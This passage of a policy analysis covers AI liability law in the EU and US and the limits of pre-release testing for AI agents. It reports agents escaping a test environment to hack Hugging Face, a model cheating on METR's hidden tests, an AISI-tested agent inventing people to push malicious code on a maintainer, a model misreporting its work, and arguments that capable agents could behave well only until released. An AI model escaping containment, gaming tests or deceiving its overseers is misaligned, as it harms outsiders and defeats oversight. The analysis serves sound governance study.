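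This rule does not apply to AI agents, because an agent has no legal duties and so cannot commit a wrong that its developer would be liable for. Hugging Face would instead have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were negligent. Weil thinks Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test. But this may have been reasonable, since a developer has to test a model with weakened safeguards to learn how dangerous it is.

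Giving AI systems legal duties would close only part of the gap. Weil draws an analogy to a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who handles a guest too roughly at the door but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Similarly, a developer would be liable if its agent broke the law to complete the task it was given, but probably not if the agent pursued a goal of its own acquired in training. The rule would therefore not cover the kind of misalignment that worries safety researchers most.

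Weil proposes strict liability for developers of the most advanced models instead. American courts already apply it to activities that remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. The owner of a tiger must pay if it escapes and mauls someone, however strong the cage was. OpenAI had forbidden such attacks, trained its models to obey and isolated the test environment, but the agents still got out. Weil thinks this shows that advanced AI belongs in the same category. Under strict liability, the developer would pay whether the models were following their task or a goal of their own.

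His argument is persuasive for models that can hack into other organisations' computers. It is less clear where the category would end, because a fairly modest model with a browser and a company credit card can also do a lot of damage. Bills in Rhode Island and New York, which Weil supports, avoid some of this difficulty by looking at conduct. If an AI system does something that would make a human liable, and neither the user nor a company that adapted the model intended it or was negligent, the developer must pay regardless of the care it took. A court would not have to decide how dangerous the model was in general, but it would have to decide what a human in the agent's place should have done, which is easy when the agent breaks into a computer and harder when it moves a database badly.

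Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah, quoted in AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), agrees with Weil that courts are unlikely to treat an AI system as they would a human wrongdoer, but he puts more weight on how courts could use negligence. He says some people favour strict liability, while others would ask whether the company was careless or the accident was unforeseeable. In his view, judges and juries could apply the existing standard of care for product design, though there is no precedent for an agent that breaks out and hacks strangers.

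Ryan Calo of the University of Washington doubts that prosecutors could win a criminal case, which would require proving at least recklessness. He is more optimistic about later civil claims, because the next company could not argue, as OpenAI could, that nothing like this had happened before. He thinks proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

Calo's point weakens the case for strict liability only slightly. To prove negligence, a victim must show both that the danger was foreseeable and what a careful developer would have done differently. Weil's main worry is that nobody has established what reasonable care means when even developers cannot verify whether a model is aligned. Each new incident makes the danger easier to foresee, but does not necessarily reveal which precaution would have prevented the incident.

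### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. If an agent deletes a customer's files, its developer cannot escape liability merely by showing that no human told the agent to do it.

AB 316 does not create strict liability. The customer still needs a legal ground for the claim, such as negligence or a defective product, and has to prove it. The defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or show that someone else was at fault. Although a developer cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. In many loss-of-control cases, the two arguments would rely on much the same facts. The law's main effect is probably to stop companies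 from avoiding liability by treating an agent as an independent wrongdoer. Weil's objection about proving fault applies in California as much as elsewhere.

On 30 September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models (Grande 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan presented her CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

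### The renewed call for European liability rules

In September 2026, four members of the European Parliament asked the Commission for an AI Liability Act. They were Benifei, Voss, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak and Michael McNamara, an Irish member who helped lead work on the July amendments to the AI Act. According to Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*, they want companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be liable even for harm that nobody foresaw, and businesses as well as individuals to be able to claim. Supporters also point out that the present framework does not fully cover models during training and testing, and they expect new rules to make lawsuits cheaper.

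These additions match the points on which the engineering firm's claim failed. Giving businesses a right to claim would remove the obstacle in Article 5, but a new law would be of little use unless it also covered professional data and economic loss. Van Sparrentak has said that the act should cover testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Risto Uuk told Jahangir that European businesses are also not fully protected when large AI companies run experiments that cause harm.

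Supporters of legislation don't all want the same law. When Parliament debated AI on 22 October, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, urged the Commission to bring back the withdrawn directive. The directive would make fault easier to prove, but a careful provider would still owe nothing. Jozef Síkela, representing the Commission, replied that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports Benifei's objection that a fine under the AI Act punishes the company without compensating the victim.

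Voss's adviser Kai Zenner, writing in a personal capacity in CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, wants a law that also regulates contracts. A start-up that adapts a large company's model may have to accept terms that make it liable for any harm. The Product Liability Directive prevents companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person, but they can still largely decide between themselves who ultimately pays. Zenner would restrict such unfair terms, require AI companies to disclose potential evidence, and replace the differing national rules on fault and causation with a single European regime.

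A July 2025 study for the European Parliament recommended strict liability instead. It concluded that neither the revised directive nor the withdrawn proposal dealt adequately with high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. Under the recommended regime, victims would not have to prove fault, but it would cover only high-risk systems as the AI Act defines them. An agent that writes and deploys code ordinarily falls outside that definition, so a law that used it would probably leave the engineering firm without a strict-liability claim.

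## The case against new duties

Opponents of new duties argue that existing law already deals with harm from AI, or should be given a chance to, and that more rules would cost companies money without making anyone safer. In January 2025, twelve industry associations asked the EU to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. The signatories included associations for medical devices, medicines, household appliances and software, and one for American companies in Europe (MedTech Europe, 2025). The European Commission withdrew the proposal later that year. In 2026, lawmakers also postponed and narrowed parts of the AI Act, and the United States government chose a voluntary agreement with the largest developers.

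### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have kept the basic rule of negligence, that a claimant must show someone was at fault, but made two parts of such a case easier.

The first was evidence. A court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage to disclose relevant evidence if the claim was plausible. If the provider refused during a lawsuit, the court would have presumed that the provider had breached the duty in question.

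The second was causation. Even with proof that a developer was careless, a victim may be unable to show how the carelessness led a complex model to do what it did. The court would have presumed this link if:

- the defendant had breached a duty meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred;
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI system did;
- the claimant had shown that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage.

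The defendant could have rebutted the presumption. The Commission gave the example of a company that fails in its duty to limit where an AI system operates, after which the system causes damage outside those limits. This example fits loss of control well. Failing to file a document would not have been enough to trigger the presumption.

The proposal would have helped the engineering firm whose servers an agent broke into somewhat, because it covered companies as well as people, and any type of damage that national law compensates. But an agent that gathers information for a report is not ordinarily high-risk, so the firm could not have used the disclosure rule. It would have benefited from the presumption only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

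The Commission deliberately kept the proposal modest. It decided against reversing the burden of proof because that might hamper innovation, and planned to consider strict liability and compulsory insurance in a review five years after the rules took effect.

### Whether existing law is enough

The law firm Reed Smith thinks ordinary civil liability and the revised Product Liability Directive should be enough. Industry associations wanted the EU to apply and test that directive before considering anything else, according to MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). The European Parliament's internal market committee also called the proposed AI Liability Directive premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

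This argument is strongest for physical products. If an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient the wrong dose, the manufacturer is already subject to medical-device law, and the patient can claim under strict liability. The AI Liability Directive would have added little for that patient.

Critics answer that other victims have no such claim. The engineering firm must rely on national fault rules, which the Commission described in 2022 as "not suited" to damage caused by AI. The law firm Simmons & Simmons likewise argues in *AI Liability Directive* that product liability and product-safety law do not adequately address the particular problems of AI. Asking to test the revised directive first was reasonable in 2025, but the directive covers only products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, so the test had not begun when agents broke into Hugging Face.

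### Whether uncertain liability discourages useful products

A company that cannot estimate what a lawsuit might cost may be unable to insure against it, and may abandon a product that would have done much more good than harm. Orgalim, an association of European technology manufacturers, warned of "unnecessary legal complexity and uncertainty" in *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). MedTech Europe added that the proposed directive would deter investment and disrupt how companies already manage responsibility.

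The Commission had used the same worry to argue for the directive. It cited a 2020 survey in which liability was the main external obstacle for companies that planned to use AI but had not started, named by 43 per cent of them. It argued that without common rules, courts in 27 countries would each adapt fault law to AI case by case, and businesses could not predict the results. It estimated that harmonised rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the European AI market.

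The survey does not settle the dispute, because companies can fear liability and still disagree about which rules would reduce that fear. Critics of the withdrawal fairly reply that it left the 27 sets of rules in place. Simmons & Simmons add that large technology companies pass risk down to smaller ones, which then face claims out of proportion to their size.

### How the proposal fell

The proposal had been in trouble for some time. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that in July 2024 Axel Voss, who later led Parliament's work on the proposal, worried that it overlapped with the new product liability rules but saw enough "loopholes" to continue. The same month, the Commission sent a version aligned with the final AI Act to Parliament and to the Council, where national governments negotiate.

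On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. The annex to its work programme, *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), gives "No foreseeable agreement" as the only reason. The Commission left open whether to make another proposal or try a different approach. The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which the American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European AI regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) considers American influence possible but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

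Voss called the withdrawal plan a "strategic mistake", Kroet (2025) reported. Poland, which chaired the Council at the time, had expressed interest in continuing work on the proposal. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025. Industry got the result it wanted, but the Commission gave political deadlock as its reason, not a finding that existing law was sufficient.

### Testing for a risk that nobody can specify

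A separate argument against more certification is that a notified body needs something definite to check, such as a stopping distance or an error rate. If nobody can describe a dangerous behaviour in advance, a standard cannot contain a test for it, and a certificate may give customers false confidence. The slow progress of the AI standards slightly supports this argument, although most of the delayed drafts concern more ordinary matters such as data quality and logging.

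In a footnote, Nannini and colleagues, who studied the draft standards closely, assign to "the domain of science fiction" a theoretical system capable of "modifying its intended domain of use or its goals" without outside control. They distinguish it from "full autonomy", their term for the fifth level of automation in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology. If systems that can change their own goals or domain of use are fiction, regulators have little reason to write tests for them. However, the footnote was clarifying a term, not opposing new duties, and the same paper concludes that some high-risk agents cannot currently comply with the AI Act.

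The paper dates from April 2026, three months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to do well in the exercise they had been given, so the attack is not good evidence that an AI system can change its own goals. The other half of the phrase, about the *domain of use*, is harder to dismiss, because the agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment and ended up in another organisation's computers without anyone's approval. Whether or not that counts as "modifying" their domain, an agent can cause a loss of control while pursuing the goal it was given, and the footnote gives no reason to treat that risk as fiction. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, evidently takes it seriously. Risto Uuk told Jahangir that she spoke in her State of the Union address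 of agents escaping their environments and of systems that might one day improve themselves.

Critics can also answer that a tester need only check whether a system stays within set limits, such as the area on a robot's map or the payments an agent is authorised to make, and does not have to foresee everything it might do. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act lend this view some support, because their list of AI types for which notified bodies can seek designation includes "Agentic AI" among emerging technologies. However, the list does not specify how those bodies should assess agents.

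### Overlapping rules

Companies complain most persistently about the number of laws. The *Joint statement* (2025) from AmCham EU, the association of American companies in Europe, warns that "additional, overlapping measures on AI would hinder innovation". The *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* from the ERT, a group of large European industrial companies, cites estimates that regulatory compliance may cost around €500 billion a year. That figure seems to cover regulation in general, so it does not show how much AI rules cost or whether they duplicate work.

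Nannini and colleagues map the AI Act and eight other sets of EU rules that may apply to an agent. The provider of a customer-service agent that looks up orders and pays refunds has to consider the AI Act's transparency rules, data protection law and, if the agent runs on an online platform, the Digital Services Act. If the agent is also used in credit or insurance decisions, it may become high-risk under the AI Act. A small company could easily spend more on working out which rules apply than on testing the agent.

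Critics answer that laws can overlap without duplicating each other. Recital 37 of the July 2026 amendments, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the AI Act addresses and states that the Act complements product laws. But lawmakers accepted part of industry's complaint. Where a product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, the Commission must limit the corresponding AI Act duties by August 2027, as long as overall protection does not fall.

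### What the Digital Omnibus changed

These amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, are the largest success so far for those who want fewer or later duties. They entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for the listed high-risk uses would have begun to apply. Lawmakers explained that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

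They postponed the rules for listed uses by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. A provider that sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. An AI recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, although providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

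AI inside a regulated product is generally high-risk only if it is a *safety component*. Under the new definition, a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the provider determines that purpose.

This exemption is narrower than it looks, because the adopted text keeps the old rule for AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Lift software that only shortens waiting times would fall outside the definition, unless a fault in it could open the doors between floors. But the health and safety exception does not mention property, so a convenience feature that could wreck a customer's belongings without endangering anyone may now be exempt.

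The Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery, which has moved to a different part of the annex. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Parliament or the Council can object to the Commission's text within two months. If an objection or another holdup delayed the text past the August 2028 deadline, learning machines would be subject only to the regulation's existing limits on self-evolving behaviour.

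The Omnibus did not change Article 55, which contains the duties that matter most for loss of control in the most capable models. It also strengthened enforcement. When a company develops both a model and the agent built on it, the AI Office can generally inspect the company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover.

### The American preference for voluntary commitments

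The United States administration also wants to reduce regulation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June aims to promote innovation and reduce burdensome rules for AI, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The order still expands federal oversight of advanced models, with a focus on cybersecurity. An earlier draft would have asked developers for access to their models 90 days before release, but the final order asks for only a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step, Fortune (2026) reported.

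On 29 September, after the summer's break-ins, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

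Supporters of voluntary commitments can point out that the companies agreed to an outside auditor within weeks, while the EU has spent years on standards that are still unfinished. Critics can answer that a company may abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and that the accord gives a victim such as Hugging Face no right to compensation. The accord might still help such a victim indirectly, because an American court deciding what a careful developer would have done could consider the precautions these companies publicly promised.

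## Whether a test before sale shows how a system will behave afterwards

Notified bodies, outside auditors and providers that assess their own products all rely on tests. Test results are useful only if a system behaves in use much as it did in the test. For the warehouse robot, that mostly requires realistic test conditions. But an AI agent may also behave differently because it is being tested, or change after the test.

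### The argument that tests fail for capable planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that for some AI systems no test before release can be both safe and informative. They are concerned with *long-term planning agents*, which are algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a goal better over a long period.

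The article's main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards the behaviour it wants. Suppose the agent aims to get as much reward as possible, and people can withhold it. A plan that removes those people from the process would then score better than one that leaves them in, and a good enough planner would find one that does. The article's press release, *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), attributes this incentive to long-term planning agents in general.

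A developer would want to know whether its agent would act on this incentive. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, raises the problem of how to find out without giving the agent an opportunity to escape control. For example, a tester might want to know whether an agent would copy itself to an outside server. If the tester provides a real server and connection, the agent may get out. If the tester builds an imitation, the result is informative only if the agent believes the imitation is real. An agent that recognises the test could work out that the developer will release it only if it passes, which would give it a reason to behave well until it is released.

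Cohen told Jakub Kraus, host of the Center for AI Policy's podcast, that researchers could spend years showing that such tricks work on the most advanced agents of the day, and that none of this work would apply to the first agents able to see through the tricks. The article therefore proposes that developers should be barred from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the ban once scientists could verify that such an agent was safe.

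The argument holds only if the agent recognises the test and has a goal that good behaviour during the test would serve. A model that recognises a test but has no such goal would behave the same way afterwards, so signs of recognition do not prove that a good result is misleading, though they do make it harder to rely on. The argument also concerns agents more capable than those of 2024. Cohen told Kraus that the language models of the time counted as reinforcement learners, but weak ones, because most of their ability came from imitating human text.

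Cohen has also suggested a design to avoid the problem, called *Boxed Myopic AI*. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and stops earning reward before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside the room can raise its reward. An assessor could inspect the room and the reward rule, much as a notified body inspects the fence around a robot. Cohen concedes that such an agent would be inconvenient for some business uses because it couldn't interact quickly with the outside world.

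### Models that recognise tests or cheat on them

Some models already show signs of recognising tests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra, released in September. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the two models performed about equally well on most alignment tests, though the newer one more often left known obstacles out of its reports. He thinks the similar scores are a bad sign because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

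That may be right, but more frequent recognition does not show how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. To measure that, testers would have to compare how the model behaves when it recognises a test with how it behaves when it does not. They could also use tasks that look less like tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. The model should find it harder to tell real work apart from ordinary use, although OpenAI's employees may make different requests from customers.

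Cheating causes a different problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it put code into its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests that would mark its work. In another it dug out hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts:

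| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. A notified body would be in an awkward position if its own measurement failed and it had to rely on the manufacturer's.

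The evaluation tested the model's ability rather than whether it stays within its authority, but it clearly showed the model breaking the rules of a task to get a better score, which is one way of exceeding authority. METR was somewhat reassured that the misconduct was so open, but warned that a later model with a cleaner record might have learned to avoid detection. Nobody can rule that out before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

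METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### AISI's 122 runs

An evaluation in July 2026 revealed much more serious conduct, although the evaluators were not looking for it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. It tested seven models over 122 runs. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity so it could see the most the models could do.

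In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

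Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the five remaining models took none in 44 runs. These figures don't show that Mythos 5 exceeds its authority about one time in five, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent. That agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

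The task may have encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to act against outsiders, because AISI had not thought this clearly necessary for models with alignment training. Some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. AISI also does not know when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it treated the exercise as fiction. The incident shows that agents can act this way without being asked, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a commercial product with its filters on.

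It also shows how easily an assessor might miss such conduct. The evaluation measured skill at breaking into networks. AISI discovered the conduct because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An assessor who recorded only whether each agent solved the challenge might have reported nothing unusual.

The incident fits Cohen and colleagues' dilemma fairly well. The real internet connection made the evaluation informative, but it also put strangers at risk. AISI is now adding finer controls on internet access, as well as monitoring that can block an action as it happens, while trying to keep the tests realistic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) goes further for training, where the company now considers it responsible to give its most advanced models no live internet access. These precautions seem sensible, but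 an agent may find it easier to recognise a more artificial setting as a test.

### Two tests that rank the same models differently

OpenAI and AISI both tested whether GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to exceed its authority, and they got opposite results. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, reports that in OpenAI's test Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

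On 28 September AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, which Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* names as Sol and GPT-5.5. Supply-chain attacks reach a target through software that it takes from someone else. The Next Web reported the same month that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent.

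Both results can be correct, because the tests used different tasks. But a customer who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra stays within its authority. Socket objects that OpenAI left the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although its system card described them.

The software around a model matters too. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with Nannini and colleagues' paper, tested nine models as office agents that could list, read and write files. Each of the 157 test sequences contained up to 20 requests. Most began with harmless edits and later introduced a risky one, such as weakening an approval rule. The researchers counted a failure only if a file ended up in a predefined unsafe state, so a model that refused but made the edit anyway still failed.

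The models failed 44.4 per cent of the time overall, with failure rates ranging from 20.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In scenarios based on the Code of Practice's loss-of-control category, the average failure rate was 93.3 per cent. When the researchers ran GPT-5.3 inside OpenAI's Codex software, its failure rate fell to 3.8 per cent, but it also did less of the harmless work. A model's test result in one piece of software may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will behave in another.

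The 93.3 per cent figure is weaker evidence about loss of control than the name of the category suggests, because a simulated user asked for the dangerous change in these scenarios. The agent failed to recognise that the instruction was bad, rather than acting beyond what it was asked to do.

### A failed test that stopped a release

Tests before release recently exposed safety problems in a model that its provider then withheld, which is the result supporters of assessment hope for. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had authority for without checking with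 the user.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it overcome obstacles. A customer who judged the model only by how many tasks it completed might well have preferred it to the safer one.

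This case is evidence that tests can detect a tendency to exceed authority. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra for that tendency, compared the result with an earlier model's and gave up a planned product. The case does not contradict Cohen and colleagues, because their argument is about agents capable enough to behave well until they have passed the tests, and GPT-6.1 Astra evidently did not behave well during testing.

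Outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests were. Neither Rai nor Digital Trends gives a failure rate or the number of trials, and OpenAI set the standard that the model failed to meet. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. OpenAI does not treat good test results as sufficient. It writes that during research it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on isolating its models, and it monitors them in most settings after that.

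### How much a clean result proves

The GPT-6.1 tests were convincing because the model failed them, and one clear failure is enough to show that a system can exceed its authority. A certificate depends on a pass, which shows only that the system did not exceed its authority during those tests.

If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. An agent that handles 10,000 jobs a day could still misbehave about 30 times a day.

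Thirty errors a day might be tolerable from an invoice agent with a low payment limit, but would not be from an agent that could shut down a hospital's computers. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and do not influence one another. AISI's agents did influence one another, and the estimate would be far too optimistic if a model behaved better when it recognised a test.

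*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent is unsafe on a given input. The proof starts from a program for which no algorithm can identify all the unsafe inputs. For each input to that program, it constructs an agent that is unsafe on the agent's given input exactly when the program is unsafe on the program's input. An algorithm that could check every agent could therefore identify all the program's unsafe inputs, which is impossible. The result holds even for agents that always finish computing their response, as language models do.

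This matters less for product law than the title suggests, because a notified body does not have to classify every possible agent correctly. It can refuse a certificate whenever the provider fails to show that its agent is safe, and it can still approve an agent simple enough to check, such as one that can only read a single mailbox. It will therefore refuse some safe agents. No method can avoid this entirely, because the theorem also establishes that no procedure can list all the safe agents.

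### When a change requires a new assessment

A system may change after it passes a reliable test. Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines which changes count as a substantial modification, and Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system after such a change. This requirement applies whether the provider sells the system again or the same customer keeps using it.

Article 43(4) also contains an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. For instance, a provider could plan to retrain a recruitment system every month on new applications, as long as its accuracy stayed within a stated range.

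The exception is reasonable, because nobody could sell a learning system that needed a new certificate every time it learned. But it gives the provider a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. A notified body could reject a phrase such as "the system adapts to user behaviour" as too vague, but providers of most listed high-risk systems assess themselves, so usually no outsider would read the description before the sale.

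Nannini and colleagues apply these rules to changes in agents. In their reading, an agent is not substantially modified when it chooses a tool from a documented list, uses information from earlier in the same session or looks up documents, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour. Updating the agent's model weights with data from use may be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover it.

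The third kind, *behavioural drift*, is the most difficult. An agent may find new ways to combine its tools, or its behaviour may gradually change as it builds up memory over many sessions. Nobody releases a new version, so there is no obvious moment to reassess the agent.

This is also a problem in general product law. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Blue Guide treats a software change as creating a new product only if three conditions are met: the change alters the product's functions, type or performance in a way not foreseen in the first risk assessment, it changes the hazard or increases the risk, and someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service. They point out that this test suits a firmware update but not an agent that changes a little every day, and call the mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. The third condition is less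 of a problem for high-risk AI, because Article 43(4) expressly covers a system that stays with the same customer, but it is still unclear when gradual drift becomes a "change".

### A refund agent whose memory changes its decisions

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent to decide refund claims. The agent may approve claims of up to €100 by itself and must pass larger ones to an employee. After each case it saves a short note, and it consults these notes in later cases. The shop also uses the agent's assessment of customers to decide who may pay in instalments, which makes the agent high-risk because it is used in credit decisions.

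Before the sale, the provider tests the agent on 1,000 past claims, and it approves 62 per cent of them. In the first month, several claims with blurred photographs turn out to be false, so the agent notes that blurred photographs suggest fraud and begins to refuse claims that include them. Customers it refuses rarely send better evidence, so it seldom learns that some of them were honest. After six months, it approves 41 per cent of claims and refuses credit to more customers with old phones. The code, model weights and instructions are the same as on the day of the test.

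The first legal question is whether the AI system has changed at all. It seems to have changed, since the memory affects every decision and is part of what the customer is running, though the provider might argue that it hasn't because no software was replaced.

It also matters whether the provider foresaw the change. If the documentation mentions only that the agent "keeps notes", the provider foresaw the memory but probably not its effect on refunds and credit. If the documentation gives a permitted range of 55 to 70 per cent for the approval rate on the original test claims, a fall to 41 per cent is clearly outside the plan. It is less certain whether Article 43(4) could protect a planned change of this sort, because the Act does not specify whether storing notes counts as continuing to learn when the model itself stays frozen.

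Finally, the change must either affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. The agent still decides refunds and helps with credit, so its purpose is the same. The change may well affect compliance if the agent now falls below its stated accuracy, or if the feedback loop makes its credit assessments biased. In that case, the drift would probably be a substantial modification, and the provider would have to assess the agent again.

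So far, the agent is performing badly, but this is not a loss of control. The case would become a Deviation if the agent noted that employees usually approve claims of €150 and then began paying them itself. A €100 limit built into the payment software would prevent those payments, whatever the agent's memory contained.

### Drift that nobody can trace

The provider can detect the drift only if it keeps the right records. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving the agent's state at set intervals, including its memory, available tools and the policies that bind it. The refund provider could then rerun the original 1,000 claims with the memory from the first month and with the current memory. Because the claims are the same, a change in customers could not explain a difference in the results. If the agent approves between 60 and 64 per cent of claims in repeated runs with the old memory, and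 about 41 per cent with the current one, the difference is also too large to be ordinary variation.

Without saved versions, the provider could not tell whether the agent had changed or had merely received more doubtful claims. According to Nannini and colleagues, such untraceable drift keeps a high-risk agent from complying with the AI Act. The provider cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed, or notice when it stops doing so, and therefore fails the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale.

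The conclusion follows from the Act's requirements, but Nannini and colleagues wrote before the July amendments and treat those requirements as already binding. For listed uses such as credit scoring, they now apply only from December 2027. Until then, the rules do not require any assessment if the refund agent's behaviour drifts.

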